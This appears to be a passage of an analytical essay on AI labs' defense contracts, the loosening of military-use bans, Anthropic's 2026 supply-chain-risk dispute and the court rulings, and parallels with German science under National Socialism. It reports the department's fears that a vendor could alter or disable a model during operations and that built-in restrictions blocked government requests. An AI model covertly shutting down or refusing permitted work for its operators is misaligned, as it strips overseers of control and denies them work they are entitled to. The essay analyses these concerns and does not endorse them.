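Governments can also help with electricity, land and permits. In early 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the US government was loosening rules on building data centers, including rules on nuclear power supply and construction on federal land. President Trump had also personally presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI. This gave the project a presidential endorsement and let Trump announce a large investment in America.

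Limits on selling advanced chips to China help American AI labs by holding back their Chinese competitors, while limits on selling AI models abroad hurt them by reducing the number of customers they can sell to. Labs therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who set export policy, even if they never sell the government anything.

### What labs offer

In the 2025 contracts, all four labs agreed to provide much more than models. They would comment on the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of coming models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise". Google also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. In February 2026 OpenAI added engineers to its contribution, and the military can place them with its combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations).

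A supplier that advises its customer on strategy can influence what the customer buys. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that letting labs report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf considers their forecasts poorly supported by evidence and skewed toward dangers that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. But few people outside the labs know what the next models will be able to do, so the department may have to accept biased advice or go without.

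People also move between the two sides. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names several officials with backgrounds in the industry, including Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a former executive at the AI contractor Scale AI. American AI policy has not reached the point that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society did in the 1920s, when it recruited so many senior officials and industrialists to its governing bodies that, in Hachtmann's words, quoted by Ash, it "negotiated with itself".

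Companies also give politicians money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that did. The firms' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60%. Traditional arms makers still spend far more.

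Arguments about rivalry with China are an ideological resource in Ash's sense. They give officials a reason to spend money and move fast, and companies a reason to ask for fewer rules. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies have presented heavy regulation as a danger to national security. If that argument persuades a government to leave frontier models largely unregulated, the labs could benefit far more than they would from any contract.

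The other half of what Mehrtens' disciplines supplied was political loyalty, which is easiest to see when the state thinks it is missing. The Department of War had the knowledge it wanted from Anthropic but doubted the company's loyalty. It did not reject Claude for being a poor product, and US Central Command reportedly kept using it in the bombing of Iran after the department announced its ban. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks. Anthropic would say that it was loyal to the country and disagreed with one department, a distinction that Mehrtens' formula does not make.

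### How much the contract money explains

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That base offering comes to about $81 billion. If Anthropic had collected its full $200 million ceiling, the money would equal about 0.25% of the offering. The ceilings of all four labs together come to about 1%.

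The comparison is rough because a share sale brings in capital once, while a contract brings in revenue that can lead to more. Anthropic was also much smaller in July 2025, when $200 million would have mattered more to it. But the contract is still a minor source of funds, even with a generous allowance for growth. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's metals institute, by contrast, depended on rearmament money in a way that none of these four labs does.

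Total defense spending on AI companies is larger. The Bulletin's nine firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their work with the department in the last fiscal year. But some of the nine are not frontier labs, so the figure is a poor estimate of what frontier labs earn.

Direct contract money therefore does little to explain the labs' interest in defense work. The contracts are more valuable for the later work they lead to. They paid for prototypes that became the basis for the tools now on the classified networks. Since 2016 the Pentagon has been able to turn a successful prototype built under one of its fast-track agreements into a production contract without a new competition. A lab that stayed out of the first round would have found it harder to enter later.

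The government's goodwill is probably worth more to Anthropic than anything else the government can give it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes toward it could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, listed the Pentagon among the stated risks. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of fear. But Anthropic's market value, roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, also supports the claim that goodwill matters more than the contract. A fall of little more than a hundredth of 1% in the share price would have cost shareholders as much as the whole contract could have paid.

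The other labs need different things. OpenAI's plans depend on an enormous build-out of computing, so it has strong reasons to value permits, land and power. Google already has data centers and plenty of money. It stands to gain more from giving millions of government employees access to Gemini, and its price of 47 cents is consistent with that. xAI stood to gain a good deal from respectability in the summer of 2025. It also has reasons to keep officials happy that have little to do with AI, because its parent company, SpaceX, depends on the government for much of its rocket business.

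These are inferences from each company's position. Internal documents could show that executives cared more about something else, such as patriotism, which a price does not reflect. But the inferences give a clearer idea of what pressure would work. A government that wants a lab to loosen a safety commitment can threaten the lab's reputation, permits or access to other customers, and damage to any of these could hurt the lab more than losing the contract.

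### The labs' own appeals

By the four-part test, labs have mobilized themselves if they made an unprompted offer, changed their aims, expected a return and could have refused.

Policy submissions usually fail the first part because governments publish requests for comment and companies answer them. Answering an open invitation is ordinary lobbying, even when the submission contains a great deal of flattery and self-interest.

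On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published *AI and International Security*, a national security paper that nobody had commissioned. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior security officials and experts, then listed the technical questions that AI developers should help governments answer. These include whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations and when AI will speed up militarily important science.

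The paper illustrates the second question with nuclear submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make about a century of progress, at the old pace, by 2040. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment. The example is hypothetical, and the paper avoids predicting dates, but the possibility gives a defense planner a powerful reason to want regular contact with an AI lab.

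Pruet and colleagues make the offer openly, writing that progress will depend on better information from AI labs, as work on deterrence and non-proliferation depended on nuclear scientists during the Cold War. The comparison likens a commercial company to scientists, many of whom worked for the state, and implies a lasting role for the labs in national strategy.

The paper gets a mixed result on the four-part test. It passes the fourth part because OpenAI could easily have declined to write it. It mostly passes the first, although OpenAI's 2025 contract already required similar advice, and several of the people interviewed had called for closer work with technology companies. The only return the paper names is a better understanding of AI's consequences, which would help companies make responsible decisions. OpenAI probably expected influence too. It signed its agreement for classified networks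 three weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the paper and the agreement are connected.

The case is weakest on the second part. The paper proposes research and does not show that OpenAI changed its priorities to suit the state. The contracts are better evidence of changed aims, because they provide for refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. By September 2026 the department was deploying versions of frontier models tuned for military use. But the labs made those changes after the department had offered to pay for them, and the public record does not show who first proposed the arrangement. The evidence on the Society's secret army work in the 1920s has the same gap.

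Other companies have met only one of the two conditions for self-mobilization, which are changing their aims and acting without state demand. In October 2024 Sankar of Palantir published a manifesto urging the Pentagon to buy technology faster and with fewer rules. No official had demanded it, but Palantir had sold software to the security services for years, so it did not have to change its aims. Sion Power, which made batteries for electric cars, recently changed its aims and turned to military drones, but it did so in response to clear signs that the Pentagon was buying. A frontier lab would meet both conditions if it redirected its research toward military problems first and looked for a military customer afterwards.

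### Whether governments would have come anyway

Labs that stress national rivalry may help create the situation they describe. Leicht calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving AI, or decisions about it, from civilian and commercial hands into the national security system.

The argument starts in early 2025, when little of this had happened. Defense spending on AI was tiny, and when Trump presented Stargate he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits, although OpenAI stressed the geopolitical ones. The government also had good reasons to hold back. Private investors were already paying for progress, and Trump's allies in the technology industry disliked both public spending and state control. Phones, computers and the internet had also become strategically vital while staying mostly in commercial hands.

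Yet prominent people in AI spoke as if a security takeover were certain, and Leicht thinks many of them had reasons to want one. An established lab can use secret work and close contacts with officials to keep new competitors out. Defense contractors gain customers, and safety advocates gain a way to interest Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product. Everyone else then prepares for the predicted takeover by rewriting proposals in security terms, and funding and policy shift in the same direction. Leicht jokes about the rush to rename safety institutes, as Britain had just done.

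Since Leicht wrote, the labs have gained defense contracts and places on classified networks, and the National Security Agency has begun helping to decide which models the government tests. These changes could be the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy, or the forecast could simply have been correct. Leicht acknowledges the second possibility when he allows that AI may have been more important to security than he thought.

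Frank Kendall, who spent decades in senior Pentagon posts, holds the opposing view. "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted," he told the Bulletin. History supports his basic point, because the Pentagon tried hard to get Silicon Valley's technology without needing a lab to persuade it. In April 2015, before OpenAI existed, Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University to win back Silicon Valley and announced a new unit to buy from it. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big attempt to use AI in intelligence work, after its employees protested in 2018. Other companies carried on, and the project became permanent.

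When companies pressed the Pentagon to buy faster, as Sankar did in his manifesto, they were repeating a complaint that officials had made for decades. On September 10, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained that the Pentagon's rules were driving businesses away.

Leicht's argument better explains how soon the US government became involved, and on what terms, than why it did. The 2026 executive order on testing models became softer than an earlier version after David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, made changes. Someone with different interests might have approved a stricter order. China offers a partial comparison. Leicht found that, in early 2025, the Communist Party treated AI labs more like car makers than like its military contractors, although AI mattered to China's security too. A state's interest in AI can evidently take more than one form.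 Most plausibly, the US government would have become involved anyway, and companies affected how soon it did so, which firms it chose and how few conditions it imposed.

Leicht also warns that securitisation is hard to reverse once companies have defense contracts and the Pentagon has a budget for them. Hachtmann described the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's position by 1936 similarly, as a golden chain. Anthropic's experience suggests the labs are not yet in that position. It lost its place in classified work, but within nine months of the break it raised $81 billion from investors who knew about the dispute. The same refusal would have hurt a lab with less access to private money much more.

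## Limits on military use and what became of them

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, which had already removed some of its limits on military use, lost its defense business because it refused to drop the last two. Between those dates, every leading American lab that had a rule against military work loosened or deleted it, most of them before the Pentagon had made any public demands.

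### How the early bans ended

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, days after telling employees that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, wrote in the same document that the company would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

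Google may have lost a large contract because of the pledge. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but they name no application that Google will refuse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google won its Pentagon award five months later. The timing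 is consistent with Google clearing the way for defense work, but without internal documents that link is only plausible. Competition is about as plausible an explanation, since several rivals had already loosened their own rules.

OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when the company rewrote them without those words. It kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. It soon added that some national security work fit its mission, and that it was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording appeared to forbid that work.

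In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones. OpenAI had not changed its rule against developing weapons, but it evidently read the rule as allowing software that helps soldiers destroy an attacking drone. That interpretation is defensible, but few people who read the policy in January 2024 would have expected it.

Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models under a license that forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. On November 4, 2024, it announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban. Days earlier, news reports had described a tool built on Llama by researchers with links to the Chinese army. Meta cannot take a model back from someone who has downloaded it, so the ban had mostly constrained people who chose to follow it, including American contractors.

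Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024. The exceptions allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept the rules against designing or using weapons and against malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms for the department's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The list of permitted uses had grown, although Anthropic may never have considered a government's authorized hacking malicious.

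| Lab | Earlier wording | Later wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons meant to injure people, no surveillance that breaks international norms (2018) | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights (2025) | Dropped |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses (until January 2024) | No use of the service to harm people or develop weapons | Military ban dropped, weapons rule reinterpreted |
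| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | Same ban, with an exception for US national security (November 2024) | Narrowed |
| Anthropic | General usage policy, with an exception for foreign intelligence analysis (June 2024) | More exceptions, but no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans (January 2026) | Narrowed, then kept at a cost |
| xAI | No ban on military use | Any lawful use (2026) | Not graded, since there was no limit to test |

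Meta and Anthropic relaxed their rules only for national security customers, which points to those customers and not to general competition as the cause.

These changes come close to self-mobilization. The labs adapted their rules to suit the state, expected business or influence in return, and could have refused without losing much, as Google had in 2018. It is less clear that they acted before anyone asked. Officials had courted Silicon Valley for a decade and may well have made private requests that have never become public.

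### The demand for any lawful use

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute. The two sides mostly did not contest the facts it sets out. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers.

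Anthropic's limits on these models were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Before the dispute, the department had not treated the limits as a danger, and its security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

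In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This narrowed the restrictions again, and it is the clearest case of a government's demand causing such a change, because Anthropic made the concession in response to the demand.

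On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows. The order was part of a memorandum on AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, the officials negotiating with Anthropic could not accept its two limits as written without violating the order.

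Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Lin described the emails as respectful, but the public argument was less so. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* in February. Hegseth told the press that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

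Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

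Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. They make more sense as bargaining, in which an official makes any threat that might hurt.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

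### Each side's reasons

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. This was a judgment about current models that better ones could change. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the existing laws. An agency can lawfully hold many scattered records about people, and a model can turn them into detailed profiles of millions. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose.

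Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one. On this view, a company that declines certain work and says so beforehand leaves its customer free to go elsewhere.

The department mainly argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that elected officials answer for how it acts within the law, so a supplier that adds its own limits puts its executives' judgment in place of theirs. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this argument more calmly than Hegseth did. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

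The department had a different concern about reliability. Michael wrote in a memorandum on March 2 that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He cited two incidents. In the first, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them for an exception to one of the limits, which Michael took to mean that they claimed the power to approve operations in real time. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation overseas. According to Bot Mutiny, news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

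Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei confirmed to the department that it did not object to this one. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

Anthropic's telephone offer added flexibility, since without exceptions the answer would always be no. But an officer facing an incoming attack would not want to depend on an executive in San Francisco answering the phone. The incident supports the department's case for refusing the contract much better than it supports the fear of sabotage.

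### From refusal to designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company "radical left" and "woke", and gave agencies that depended on Claude six months to replace it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

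Civilian agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the personnel office blocked access. Over the following days the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and others cut it off too.

The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page memorandum from Michael dated March 2 and a formal determination that Hegseth signed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received notice by letter that it was a supply-chain risk.

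### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws at once. According to the law firm Jones Walker, section 3252 of the military code covers only the department's own supply chain, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies across federal procurement. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one before Lin in California.

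In early rulings, Lin suspended all the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts.

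Lin's final ruling came on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. The president and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The two limits had been in force for two years, but nobody in the department had recorded any distrust of Anthropic until the argument became public.

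The government answered that Anthropic's refusal alone would have led to the same result. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's own lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract's terms. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She reasoned that Congress had covert attacks in mind, and that a supplier that argues openly over contract terms is not planning one. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin noted that the department remained free to buy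 its AI from another supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao applied the broader definition in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" as declining to allow. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, thinks this reading turns ordinary licensing terms into a security threat.

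On that reading, the facts that had helped Anthropic in California mattered much less. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but it decided how to train the next one, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to use old models forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the court's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One known episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

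| Question | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What was under review | Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation under the 2018 act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
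| Was notice afterwards enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because the department had to move quickly |
| Result | Set the measures aside | Upheld the exclusion |

The two courts applied different statutes, which explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The difference in statutes does not explain the disagreement about free speech, because both courts had Michael's memorandum.

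The D.C. Circuit majority has a good argument on the exclusion itself. On February 24, Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term, and Anthropic could presumably have ended the matter by accepting the term by the deadline, whatever it had said in interviews. But a dispute over a term in military contracts does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not do business with Anthropic. Retaliation explains those measures far better, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to judge them.

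The courts also differed in how much they trusted the department. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic might cause this, but the majority thought weighing such risks was up to the president and the secretary.

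Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", describe hostile and deceptive acts, and Henderson thought "manipulate" should be read the same way. Frazier (2026) supports her in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that members of Congress described quite different threats when they passed the law. Her reading seems more natural. If motive is irrelevant, the definition covers every AI lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A lab would then count as a national security risk whenever the secretary objected to its refusals.

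On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would take the case. Morse based this on the court's having reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act stands in the meantime. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that Michael has said so publicly.

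### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). The next day it published part of the contract and announced three red lines: no domestic mass surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two are almost the same as the limits Anthropic had just lost its contract over.

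The department could accept these limits from OpenAI because of how the contract words them. The contract allows the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause forbids the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The most relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapons. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for senior officials to review certain systems before the military develops or fields them. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the department can revise it without asking Congress. The clause therefore adds little to the limits on weapons that the department had already set for itself.

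OpenAI disagrees, maintaining that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. If so, the contract would add a restriction beyond existing law. The published text gives this reading some support because it cites the January 2023 directive by date. But the wording on human control refers to department policy in general and gives no date. If the directive changed, each side would have a case, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to dispute the point with its customer in the middle of an operation.

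The surveillance clause was just as weak at first. It required the department to follow the Fourth Amendment, the foreign intelligence laws and its own directives, all of which already bound it. Government agencies can lawfully buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a promise to obey the law does not stop them from running that data through a model. In a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) in Anthropic's case, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that existing law gives people too little protection from AI surveillance.

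After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the department added language to their deal on March 2. The models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the department agreed that this rules out deliberate tracking with purchased data. It also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement before using the service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

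The amended clause does limit something the law permits, the deliberate monitoring of Americans with bought data. It is considerably stronger than the clause on weapons, but it has gaps. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that begins with a foreign target and sweeps in Americans. A government lawyer could also use the clause's opening language about consistency with applicable laws to argue that it forbids nothing lawful.

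In addition to the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on running the models on its own cloud servers, keeping its own safety filters on them, and having engineers with security clearances work alongside the department. Unlike a contract, a filter can block a request. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders cannot inspect the filters to see who is right.

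The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the filters legally awkward. The majority said a supplier is a risk if it controls its product so as to deny a function, and OpenAI would be doing that if its software refused a lawful request from the military. The department's agreement to the filters protects OpenAI, but only while both sides want to keep it.

Google's agreement for classified work is weaker, according to The Information's account of it in April 2026. The department may use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. The contract says the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" expresses a hope, and "appropriate" lets the department decide how much oversight is enough. In 2018 Google would not build autonomous weapons at all. Under the contract, Google also has no right to veto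 lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks.

xAI accepted any lawful use for classified work in February 2026, days before Anthropic's deadline, and has announced no limits of its own on that work. Hegseth could therefore tell Amodei truthfully that other suppliers did not raise Anthropic's concerns.

These contracts make Anthropic's dispute look narrower than either side made it sound. The department cut off Anthropic for insisting on limits, then days later gave OpenAI a limit on surveillance that is stricter than the law requires. Michael's "very close" email suggests he thought Anthropic's drafts were nearly acceptable too. The department seems to have objected most firmly to letting a supplier decide whether a use was allowed. Under OpenAI's terms, that depended mostly on the law and the department's policies.

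### The price of refusing

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by half or more, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

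Anthropic gave these figures while asking a judge for emergency relief, so it had every reason to present the damage as severe. Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month, and nobody knows what they would have cost had they continued. But the surviving designation still does harm. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the designation requires. A cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its defense work involves it.

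The government had come to depend on Anthropic as well. It banned Claude but gave the department up to six months to keep using it while finding a replacement. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic, which was fighting the government in two courts, had offered it access to Mythos and had put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

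Earlier offers of this kind had helped to create the dispute. Anthropic had voluntarily sought clearances, built special models for the national security agencies and relaxed its terms for them. Each step made Claude more useful to the military and restrictions on it more of a nuisance. The two limits applied to an experimental tool in 2024, but by early 2026 they applied to software that the military used in operations, and officials could describe the same limits as a threat to soldiers' lives. The dispute also required a change of policy at the top, since the department had kept approving Claude for sensitive work through the summer of 2025 with the limits in place. But Hegseth would probably not have threatened to compel Anthropic if the military could easily have done without Claude.

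Google's experience in 2018 suggests that the consequences of refusing military work have become much more severe. Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract, before the military had come to rely on its models. It lost some business and some goodwill in Washington, but nobody designated it a security risk, and it was able to return to military work when it wanted to.

A lab that wants to keep its own limits now has reason to settle them before the military adopts its model. Under the January directive it would probably not get the contract, but that would harm it much less than a designation. The D.C. Circuit has made refusal riskier for a lab whose model the military already uses. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Because the replacement would know what had happened to Anthropic,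 the department might not need to state the threat.

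## Political neutrality and who decides how a model is used

When Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand to allow any lawful use of its models, the two sides disagreed about what a supplier of technology is responsible for. A common view is that an AI lab makes a tool and the state is responsible for how it uses the tool. In a 1990 essay, Herbert Mehrtens attacked the scientific version of this view, which he called "irresponsible purity."

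### Mehrtens' case against purity

Mehrtens argued in six theses, which Walker paraphrases, that disciplines in mathematics and the natural sciences define themselves by pure research alone, so that a mathematician is simply someone who solves mathematical problems. This definition lets a discipline pursue its own interests and ignore moral and political questions unless they affect its output. It also makes the discipline fairly independent of changes of government.

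In practice, every discipline also includes applied work, lobbying and publicity, but the narrow definition can hide these activities from outsiders and even from members. Disciplines gain legitimacy and some power by accommodating whoever rules, exploiting rivalries among the powerful and guarding their monopoly on expertise. They exist because they produce knowledge that can become a means of power, which was as true under National Socialism as elsewhere.

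Mehrtens thought moral judgments made sense for individuals but not for a discipline. He preferred to ask how a discipline shapes its members' idea of themselves. He once heard the head of a large research institute threaten a scientist who had helped produce a critical book for the institute's anniversary. The head had considered him a good scientist until then, but now said that anyone who spent his time that way could hardly be one.

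Mehrtens compared Ludwig Bieberbach and Emil Julius Gumbel to show how mathematicians remember politics. Bieberbach embraced National Socialism once Hitler was in power and promoted an "Aryan mathematics". *Mathematics in times of anger* reports that he joined the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, in November 1933 and took part in its parades, sometimes with his children. Gumbel was a pacifist and applied mathematician who published statistics on right-wing violence in the Weimar Republic and then went into exile. Even colleagues at Heidelberg who supported the republic saw his activism as a threat to the university's reputation.

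Mathematicians kept Bieberbach's theorems and condemned his politics, and he became a warning against mixing mathematics with politics. Mehrtens argued that they forgot Gumbel because they found his mathematics too shallow and his activism embarrassing. The profession therefore had no figure who combined scientific authority with responsible politics. Gumbel was not entirely forgotten, since statisticians still use the Gumbel distribution to estimate the size of floods and other extremes. But they know him for the formula and not for his work on political violence, which tends to support Mehrtens' point.

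### Being apolitical as an ideology

Walker's research on physicists suggests that being apolitical can work as an ideology, with its own rules about whose conduct counts as political. Albert Einstein was abroad when Hitler took power and publicly criticized the purge of Jewish civil servants. Walker's *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context* reports that Max von Laue, one of Einstein's staunchest public supporters, wrote privately to chide him for "political" conduct. Planck defended Einstein's science but agreed that his political conduct had made it impossible for him to stay in the Prussian Academy.

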